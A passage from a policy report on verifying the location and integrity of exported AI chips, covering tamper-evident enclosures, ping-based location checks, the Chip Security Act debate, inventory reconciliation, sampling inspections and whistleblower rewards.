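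Erasing the key stops a smuggler from putting it in a decoy, but leaves a working processor to sell. The verifier would learn of the problem only because the chip had stopped answering, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that miss it. Disabling the chip destroys what the smuggler's customer is paying for, so it reduces both the gain from diversion and the chance of getting away with it. It also makes a false alarm much more harmful to an honest holder.

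A fingerprint can also be built into the enclosure. In one design, the system derives its key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Breaking the wall changes those properties, so the system can no longer produce the key. Unlike active sensors, this design doesn't need a battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to counter some attacks.

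Secure enclosures already protect specialised cryptographic processors. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, a US government standard since superseded, defined four increasing levels of security. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under this family of standards. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

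AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an intruder a way in. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts. Sealing a whole rack of chips would be quicker to develop than sealing each one, but an attacker who got into the rack would have access to all of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so a sealed group can keep working after a few fail.

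### Matching the protection to the holder

Perfect protection may not be necessary, because Ansari's three tiers of adversary would attack a chip in different ways. Commercial firms trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which manufacturers can in principle address with existing techniques. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. States with specialised laboratories could take a chip apart and alter its circuits.

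Ansari says evasion has to cost more than compliance for the first two tiers. For states, the standard is tamper evidence, meaning that tampering must leave a trace, either in the chip or as a discrepancy in a register.

The cost of an attack depends heavily on how many chips the holder wants to divert. Let *K* be the cost of developing the attack, *m* the cost of repeating it on each chip, and *n* the number of chips. The average cost per chip is then

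*K*/*n* + *m*.

Suppose an attack costs $5 million to develop and $2,000 to repeat on each chip. Attacking 100 chips would cost $52,000 per chip, more than the roughly $25,000 a smuggler might gain by selling an H100 at double its original price. Attacking 1,000 chips would cost $7,000 per chip, which could be profitable, depending on the risk of a penalty. If each chip instead needed $30,000 of laboratory work, the attack would lose money at any scale.

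Good designers therefore try to keep *m* high. Giving every chip its own key helps, because extracting one key does not reveal the others. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter or probe thousands of chips one at a time. A software flaw shared by every chip is far more dangerous, since exploiting it again may cost almost nothing. Sabotage during design or manufacturing is also far more dangerous, since it could weaken an entire production run before the first chip is sold.

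Adversaries differ in how much they mind being caught, as well as in their resources. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper evidence deters a covert adversary, who needs to appear compliant. It does little against a government that has openly abandoned a treaty, because that government would break the seals openly. Petrie and Aarne conclude that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a holder has done, but that a binding promise about future use requires chips that can disable themselves.

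Secrecy also limits the size of an operation. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, because any employee who knew might report it. However, dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's deception over vehicle emissions. A state might assign hundreds of specialists to the task in secret, or thousands if it no longer cared about secrecy.

The tiers can overlap in practice. If the $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case had sold for 1.5 times their original price, the gross profit would have been about $255 million. A smuggler with that much at stake has a commercial motive but could afford the kind of laboratory work that Ansari associates with states.

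### The case against relying on the chip

Nobody has yet shown that an AI chip can stay secure in the hands of a capable adversary. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find that built-in security features face "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side may not trust. They think states will probably be able to get around both these features and separate monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. Their preferred system would combine six largely independent ways of checking compliance, half of which rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work.

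*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. The paper draws on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

Supporters of on-chip protection concede much of this. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but say early ones may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't estimate the cost of doing so for each additional chip.

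The argument for tiered protection depends on that cost, *m*. If it were $50,000, even an imperfect enclosure would make most commercial smuggling unprofitable, but $500 would be a minor expense. Ansari has good reasons to think that physical attacks are hard to repeat thousands of times, but without a measured cost, a government can't be sure that evasion would cost more than compliance. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of existing AI chips, which would be a relatively cheap way to start estimating *m*.

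Better hardware would also take years to have much effect. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer starts designing them to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work. Separate devices fitted to existing chips could arrive sooner, but might be easier to disconnect.

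For now, a correct reply from a chip's key is reasonable evidence of the chip's identity when the holder is compliant or careless, but weaker evidence when the holder is a well-funded smuggler. A fingerprint could eventually be stronger evidence because there is no stored key to attack, but no one has yet made a determined attempt to imitate one.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready, and that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments allowed it. Access would also make fingerprinting much harder to cheat, because in a remote check the verifier can't see what is producing the answer. An inspector who chose a GPU, put it in the verifier's own server and ran the program there would know that the answer came from that GPU and not from a simulation on the holder's computers.

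## Checking where a chip is after it has been sold

An AI chip can pass a location check one day and leave the country the next, as reportedly happened in the Malaysian case, so the verifier needs new proof of its location for as long as the export rule covers the chip. By contrast, a buyer who tests an electronic part on delivery and finds it genuine rarely needs to repeat the test, because a genuine part doesn't turn into a fake in the buyer's equipment.

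The interval between checks limits how long a diversion can go unnoticed. If the verifier checks once a month and a smuggler moves a chip at a random time, the next check will come about two weeks later on average. Weekly visits to every data centre would cut that average to three and a half days but would cost far too much, so most proposals have the chip respond to checks automatically over the internet.

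A remote location check works only while the holder keeps the chip switched on, connected and running the right software, so the holder can end the check by unplugging a cable. The holder therefore has more power over the check than the seller of an ordinary part has over counterfeit testing after delivery.

### Measuring distance with a clock

Satellite positioning works badly for locating AI chips. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), GPS signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200. Methods that infer a chip's position from the networks around it are also easy to fool. IAPS prefers to time the chip's replies, because no holder can make a signal travel faster than light.

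Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, works like this:

1. The verifier sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places.
2. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, to make sure that the reply came from a device with the right key.
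5. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* between landmark and chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

The formula halves the total because the signal goes there and back. Suppose a reply takes 12 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers 3,600 km in that time, so the chip is within 1,800 km of the landmark. If the signal has to travel through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit is 1,200 km. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

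IAPS illustrates this with real network timings from a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would reply in about 9.3 milliseconds, which at the speed of light in fibre puts it within 933 km of the landmark, too close to be in China. If its owner sold it to a company in Shanghai, the reply would take about 48.5 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km, an area that includes both Japan and much of China, so the verifier would have to investigate.

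The result depends heavily on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the honest chip in Tokyo could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so it can't be ruled out, and the chip would fail the check although nobody had moved it. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought this might happen to more than half of honest chips. Assuming fibre speed clears more of them, but a holder could in principle beat that limit with a radio or laser link. IAPS thinks this would take a lot of effort and might not be feasible.

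Timing replies from nearby devices can locate a chip more precisely. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate a rented GPU that was supposed to be in Sofia. Timings from 30 places produced a smallest circle of 3,168 km and could not rule out Reykjavik. They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, to locate a rented Nvidia B200. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, and 168 readings placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. An older GPU with fewer devices nearby was located to within 270 km. However, nobody was trying to deceive the researchers, and in the B200 test the devices timed the server's network connection, not the GPU itself.

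Export enforcement may not need that precision. IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, as long as more of them were placed near those countries, such as in East Asia. Telling Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, would require much denser coverage.

### Why delay cannot make a chip look nearer

A holder can always make a chip look farther from a landmark by delaying its reply, but not nearer, because the reply would have to arrive sooner. Alpay and Alpay therefore call timing one-sided evidence. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one could have come from almost anywhere.

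A fast reply to a landmark in Osaka is much better evidence that a chip is outside China than a slow reply to a landmark in Shanghai, because a holder in Shanghai could simply delay the reply. IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit, after which the chip's location counts as unconfirmed. For a landmark 1,000 km from the nearest restricted territory, the limit would be 10 milliseconds at fibre speed or 6.7 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum.

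AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a holder who slows every reply will produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations. But ordinary internet traffic can be just as slow. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. At fibre speed, a 356-millisecond round trip limits the distance to 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location.

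The verifier could get tighter estimates by comparing reply times with typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. That would give up the method's main advantage, because a holder with a fast private line can beat typical delays but not the physical limit.

An attacker can also defeat the check without changing the timing of the chip's own reply. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km, which is a good reason to keep landmarks out of countries that might seize them. If someone extracts the chip's key and puts a copy in a decoy at the approved site, the decoy will reply on time, because the check measures the distance to whichever device has the key.

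### The cost of a slow answer

Device fingerprints would remove the need for a stored key, but Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to produce one, and the response time measured by the landmark includes that delay. If the verifier treated all of it as travel time, the chip could be up to 435,000 km away, which is farther than the Moon. The verifier therefore has to subtract the expected calculation time, and any error in that estimate causes an error in the estimated distance.

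If the calculation time varied by 1%, an illustrative figure, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds. In that time, light could make a round trip to a point 4,350 km away, which is farther than Singapore is from Shanghai. To reduce the uncertainty to 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the calculation time to within 0.67 milliseconds, or about 0.02%.

A program that always took exactly the same time on an untouched chip would still have a weakness. Tee and Happel warn that a holder might find a way to run the calculation faster and use the time saved to hide a longer signal journey. Finishing 29 milliseconds early would hide the same 4,350 km.

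If the verifier instead timed a quick signature and requested the fingerprint separately, a decoy with the key could answer the timed challenge from the approved site while the real chip produced its fingerprint abroad. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint ties the timing to a particular chip, but theirs took about 2.5 seconds to record on the B200, so it has the same problem.

### When a chip stops answering

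Unlike a buyer, who can reject a part that fails its test, the verifier can't reject a chip that stops responding, because the holder already has it and has usually paid for it. The holder loses something only if the verifier has a way to act on this.

Chips can fail to respond to a location check for many innocent reasons. A chip in a lorry or a warehouse cannot reply, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, so delay-based checks reveal little between export and installation. Some secure data centres have no outside connection. Chips also break, and Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

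At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips could expect to replace about 45 a year. A verifier would therefore not find it remarkable if 40 chips permanently stopped responding, but would need a very good explanation for 2,000. A smuggler who passed off diverted chips as broken would have to keep the operation small.

If silence had no consequences, anyone who expected to fail a check would stop answering. A smuggler would not need replicas, a fast private line or a laboratory to extract keys, so the cost of evasion, *e*, would be close to zero. A tracking rule therefore has to penalise unexplained silence at least as heavily as a failed check, while giving honest holders time to fix a fault.

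| Response to silence | Effect on a smuggler | Cost to an honest holder |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Has to produce the chips or explain their absence | A visit and some disruption |
| Presumption of diversion | Has to prove its innocence or face a penalty | Careful records of faults, moves and sales |
| Loss of future supply | Little, if it never planned to buy again | Severe for a growing cloud company |
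| Disabling the chip | Leaves its customer with useless hardware | Lost work if the network was at fault |

Inspection makes sense as the first step because it is the mildest response and the only one that reveals what happened, but it takes time and the host country has to let the inspectors in. A presumption of diversion shifts the work to the holder, who is better placed to show that a chip broke or that another company bought it. But a front company with no assets has little to fear from the penalty or from losing future supply, whereas a large cloud provider could hardly stay in business without new chips.

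Disabling a chip can work even when the verifier has no power over the holder. IAPS describes "region locking", which would shut a chip down if nobody could verify its location, and compares it with printer cartridges that work only in certain regions. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until its owner resolved the problem. But a disconnected chip can't receive an order to shut down, so the lock has to be built in from the start. The chip would also need its own trustworthy clock to measure the time since its last successful check. A fault in the lock or the clock could stop thousands of honestly held chips at once.

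### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's September 2026 report compares ways of locating chips on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It considers physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four. All the others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

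Opinions differ on the postal method, in which the holder has to send in randomly chosen chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as "high", the same as site visits and ping-based checks. They rate video inspections as only moderately effective because a holder could stage them or fake them with AI.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more than ping-based checks in any scenario. That is a strong result, although it depends on the model's assumptions about how often smugglers deceive each method. Pings also can't find some chips at all, such as those sitting in a warehouse.

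CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimated that setting up a basic system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald later estimated that developing the chip's firmware, its built-in software, would cost less than $1 million, and that running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range is only about the price of 500 H100s, at $25,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate leaves out the staff who would have to follow up the alarms.

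CSET recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate its leads. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would certify an independent organisation to run the servers. A manufacturer running them would have a conflict of interest, because its checks might show that it had to stop selling to some of its own customers. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be. Companies could start with any method that met the four criteria, and BIS could require a particular one after a trial period.

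According to the report, however, location checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that no enforcement system could stop smuggling completely, and that the aim is to find and break up the large smuggling rings. By that standard, a check that smugglers can sometimes evade may still be useful if it leads investigators to a warehouse they would otherwise have missed.

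### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

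*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), quotes the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips it covers when they go abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism must let someone reliably check whether a smuggler has diverted the chip. Commerce would choose among several options, including ping-based checks, periodic audits at the approved site and certification by an American company that controls the chips.

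These options would provide very different levels of protection. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a holder could prepare for them. The replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly passed this kind of inspection. Certification depends on the honesty of whoever signs the certificate. If Commerce accepted the weakest option, the Act could come into force without making smuggling much harder.

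The rule on reporting is just as important, because it determines whether a company must report a chip that stops responding. The original bill required a company to notify BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A chip that only stopped responding might never have triggered a report. The committee's text directs Commerce to require a report whenever the mechanism, after a reasonable time for repairs, still fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip.

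A later draft may have weakened this again. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a version, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill, under which the final rule "may include" such a reporting requirement, so Commerce could leave it out.

The committee's text also gives Commerce two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so Rehman calculates that they might not arrive until about four years after the Act became law. Keeping a central record of each exported chip's location and user would be optional. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million on the Act by 2031, which doesn't include manufacturers' own costs.

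The Act's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the defence bill, which Congress approves almost every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Act would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, with a final text due in December. The Act was not yet law at the start of December 2026.

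### The argument over the Act

Critics worry most about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that hospitals, companies and armed forces in the United States and allied countries use the same chips. If attackers found a flaw in the location software, they might be able to locate sensitive computers or even shut them down. The center compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip the following year, and only one commercial phone ever included it.

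*The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, responds to the charge that the Act would create another Clipper chip. It argues that the Clipper chip gave the government access to private communications, while a ping would reveal only a chip's position to within about 50 miles. Nvidia's chips can already prove their configuration to a remote computer, and the location check could use the same channel. This argument answers the Clipper charge well, but the location check could still introduce an ordinary software bug, as any new network feature could.

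On remote shutdown, the CAIS Action Fund points to a clause stating that the Act does not require any mechanism that might impair a chip, "such as a kill switch". The clause stops officials from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but its wording does not forbid a manufacturer from building one. Critics also have some reason to worry about later rules, since the original Senate bill would have required officials to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work.

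The CAIS Action Fund also tries to reassure companies that they would keep the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That fits the original bill better than the committee's text, under which a chip's unexplained silence would also lead to a report. The Fund adds that the chip's owner would control the software, which may reassure an honest company. But a smuggler who owns the chip can turn the software off, so the check depends on the response when a chip goes silent.

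The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has questioned whether the technology will work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Researchers have already made a basic version work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own location software. A cooperative holder's chip can almost certainly answer a ping, but these prototypes don't show how well the method would work on thousands of chips held by a smuggler.

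*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that smugglers could evade location checks by sending pings through other computers, and that most of the burden would fall on law-abiding companies. Timing the replies deals with part of this objection, since relaying a ping through another computer normally delays the reply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they are still a cheap deterrent, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That argument is weaker if a single network trick can fake the location of every chip in the building, rather than each chip taking separate work.

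Hoefer's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be running an American company's cloud service, or it might be used by an intermediary with ties to China.

The two sides also disagree about sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips instead of American ones that report their location. Such suspicion already exists in China, where the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in late July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip, as Schneier (2025) recounts in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The CAIS Action Fund expects location checks to increase sales to trusted countries, because without them the US government has to choose between restricting whole regions and tolerating smuggling. Both effects could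 occur at once. A customer with a Chinese alternative might refuse to be tracked, while a company in a country that faced a ban on American chips would probably accept tracking.

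## Inspections and records that do not rely on the holder

An inspector who visits a data centre because its chips have stopped sending signals needs records to compare with the chips on the racks. In counterfeit control, the buyer keeps the purchase records, picks the parts to test and reports any fakes. A holder who is hiding a diversion could falsify the records, pick a misleading sample and report nothing, so the verifier needs other sources for the records, the sample and the reports.

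### Records that other companies keep

A buyer of electronic parts keeps accurate custody records because false ones would mostly hurt the buyer itself. If a part fails, the records show which supplier has to replace it and which other equipment contains parts from the same batch. A defence contractor may also need them to prove that it bought the part from a proper source, or it could have to pay for the repair.

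A smuggler keeps records to persuade the verifier to stop looking. A front company's purchase order, lease and stock list may agree because the same person wrote all three. The smuggler has much less control over the records of other companies, such as the factory, packaging plant and server assembler that an AI chip passes through before it reaches its first holder. Each of these companies counts what it handles to get paid.

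The verifier can combine these counts into a balance. Let *M* be the number of chips made, *S* the number still with manufacturers and dealers, *I* the number that inspectors can find at declared sites, and *W* the number confirmed as destroyed. The number unaccounted for is

*U* = *M* − *S* − *I* − *W*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a similar calculation for nuclear material. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) explains that every measurement has some error, so even an honest operator's accounts may not balance exactly. Chips, however, can be counted exactly, so *U* should be zero if the records are accurate. A comparison of this kind revealed the gap in Megaspeed's stock.

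| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | How many chips exist | Some chips fail testing, and manufacturers guard their failure rates |
| Packaging | Whether finished chips match the bare chips and memory delivered | The plant may be in another country |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which server | The assembler's staff may be involved |
| Shipping and customs | Where the boxes went | The trail may stop in a transit country |
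| Power use | Whether a site uses enough electricity for its claimed chips | Other computers use electricity too |
| Resale and public tenders | Who is selling or buying chips | Private sales leave few traces |

Power use is a good check on decoys because the holder normally buys electricity from another company. In a data centre with 2,000 servers, each holding eight Nvidia B200s that use up to 1,200 watts apiece, the chips alone could draw about 19 megawatts, while a warehouse full of replicas would draw almost nothing. If the holder said that the servers were idle, an inspector could ask to see them switched on and watch the meter.

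High power use proves much less. Ansari points out that a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often such a check would raise a false alarm. If a holder had replaced its AI chips with other machines, its electricity bill might still be ordinary.

The verifier can also follow shipments without relying on the paperwork. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities put tracking devices in the packaging of selected shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. Trackers can show where a box went even if every document is false, but only for shipments that someone already suspects.

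Useful records sometimes have nothing to do with chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a Tampa case in which the supposed buyer of the processors was a property company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with a brand that did not exist. Looking up the buyer or the brand could have raised suspicion.

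Other records come from the final users. C4ADS (2024), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations in China that were buying restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026) later traced routes through universities and Southeast Asian transit points, as well as the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Such research can lead investigators back to a seller, though usually after the chips have arrived. Buyers who know that outsiders read their tenders may also stop naming the chips they want.

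Several matching records are strong evidence only if different people control them. Suppose a smuggler has an 80% chance of getting a false entry past any one record keeper. With three independent record keepers, the chance of fooling all of them is 0.8³, or about 51%. If one corrupt manager controls all three records, the chance stays at 80%. If a Super Micro executive colluded with the buyer, as alleged, a purchase order that matched the company's invoice would have proved very little.

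### One body that knows where each chip should be

A verifier can use a chip's location to detect diversion only if it also knows where the chip is supposed to be. A reply from Jakarta is unremarkable if the chip belongs to an Indonesian cloud company, but would suggest diversion if the owner registered the chip in Osaka.

Resale makes chips harder to track. Under the anti-counterfeiting rules, each company keeps its own part of the chain-of-custody record, which works as long as every company wants the record to be complete. A chip might go from its designer to a distributor, then to one cloud company and later to another. If the first cloud company closes without passing on its records, the distributor will not know who has the chip, and the second cloud company may prefer not to tell anyone.

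CSET therefore proposes making a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and checking its actual one, however many times the chip changes hands. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The chip would stay in the entity's records until someone accounted for it, so a company that sold a chip without reporting the sale would leave a visible discrepancy.

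Each candidate for keeping the register has a drawback. BIS can investigate and punish violations, but would have to collect commercial information about a very large number of chips. A chip designer already knows its first customers but has a conflict of interest. A third party would avoid that conflict but would need a legal right to demand records from everyone else. Whoever kept the register would also hold a list of where the world's most valuable computers were, which thieves and foreign governments would want.

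Holders would still have to tell this body about resales, and a front company could give it a false address. But the company would then have to justify that address at every later location check and inspection, which it would not have to do for a false entry in its own files.

The United States could register some chips at an existing checkpoint. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for exporting Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that these chips must first pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. The laboratory could also record each chip's identity and intended location.

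The licences also require exporters to identify downstream users and restrict resale. Tang and Tran expect these conditions to be hard to enforce, because a buyer can redirect the chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. A register would have the same problem wherever inspectors could not visit the address it lists.

### Choosing and testing a sample

An inspector with an accurate register still has to check whether the chips are at the site. Testing every chip at a large data centre would take too long, but a fairly small random sample can expose a large diversion.

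Suppose a company has 2,000 servers and 10% of them are decoys. An inspector picks 30 at random and runs each one. The chance that a given pick is a real server is 0.9, so the chance of finding at least one decoy is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

The result depends heavily on the share of decoys.

| Decoys among 2,000 servers | Chance that 30 random tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
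| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 200 | 96% | 29 |
| 20 | 26% | About 280 |

The size of the data centre hardly affects the chance of finding a decoy. With 20,000 servers and the same 10% share of decoys, 30 tests would still have a 96% chance of finding one. Diversions can involve much more than a tenth of a company's stock. EconoTimes reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people in a case in which 74 of 130 servers allegedly went to China. If decoys had replaced those 74, three random tests would have had a 92% chance of finding one.

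Choosing a decoy is useful only if the test then recognises it. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a paper on training nuclear inspectors, treats selection and identification as separate probabilities that together determine the chance of detection. If a share *f* of the servers are decoys and the test recognises a decoy with probability *d*, the chance that *n* tests will find one is approximately

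1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the items are decoys and the test recognises half of them (*d* = 0.5), 30 tests will find at least one decoy 79% of the time. If the inspector only reads serial numbers and the decoys have convincing labels, *d* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however large the sample. According to EconoTimes, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the August 2025 audit of the alleged replicas.

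The chance of detection also falls to zero if the holder chooses the sample. The company in the example has 1,800 real servers, so it can produce 30 that work. It could also pass if it learned the inspector's choice the day before and had time to move real servers into those positions. The inspector should therefore choose on site and keep the chosen servers in view until the test is over.

The inspector also has to compare each chip's identity with the register. Otherwise, a holder with two data centres could pass the test at both with the same servers.

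A server might also be real but incomplete. Nuclear Engineering International describes how IAEA inspectors first count items to see whether any are missing, then weigh them or measure their radiation to see whether someone has removed part of the contents. An AI server missing four of its eight processors might still start up, so the inspector should count the processors and run a demanding task on each of them.

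The sample size depends on how small a diversion the verifier wants to catch. The IAEA designs its samples to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear weapon. Tracking rules for AI chips would need an equivalent threshold. For a company with 100,000 chips, about 300 tests would give a 95% chance of detecting that 1,000 were missing. It would take about 3,000 tests to have the same chance of detecting that 100 were missing.

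Sampling is therefore much better at finding large smuggling operations than small thefts. That may be acceptable, because two alleged schemes account for most of the smuggled computing power in the public cases. Visits are also expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend keeping them for high-risk exports.

### Who would report a missing chip

When a company diverts its own chips, no cheated buyer will come forward with evidence, so the report has to come from someone else who has noticed the diversion and has a reason to speak.

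Suppliers may notice that a customer is ordering more servers than it could use. But they could lose the sale by reporting the customer, and US enforcement practice gives them some reason not to investigate. Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security, explains that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew what was happening. A supplier that never investigates a suspicious order is less likely to leave such evidence.

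A cloud company that obeys the rules has reason to report a competitor that doesn't, because it benefits when regulators stop that competitor. It also knows the market well enough to recognise an implausible price. However, it also benefits if regulators wrongly suspect an honest competitor, so its tip is a reasonable basis for an inspection but should not be enough on its own to justify a penalty.

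People with no stake in the sale can also find violations. Lawfare reports that the research firm TechInsights found a Huawei AI chip that appeared to have come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TechInsights notified TSMC, which reported the violation to US authorities, but by then millions of chips had already gone to China. The violation was illegal manufacturing for a restricted customer rather than diversion of finished chips, though here too the supplier reported the problem only after an outsider had found it.

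Employees are often the best witnesses, because someone has to pack the servers, move them and explain the empty racks. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in their effect, because so much depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If *k* people know about a diversion and each independently reports it with probability *h*, the chance of at least one report is

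1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ.

If each person who knows about a scheme has a 2% chance of exposing it, a scheme known to 50 people has a 64% chance of exposure, while one known to five has a 10% chance. If a reward raised each person's chance to 5%, these figures would rise to 92% and 23%. The calculation probably overstates the chance of exposure, since smugglers choose their accomplices for loyalty and pay them.

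### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people to report export violations. The findings in the version that reached the Senate floor specifically mention the diversion of leading-edge AI chips (congress.wiki, 2026).

*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, describes a bill under which BIS would run a secure website for whistleblower reports. A person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Whistleblowers would have confidentiality and protection from retaliation, but the bill excludes known terrorists and criminals, as well as federal employees acting within their duties. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving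 a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Section 818 also sets a 60-day deadline, but for the company that finds a counterfeit rather than for the government.

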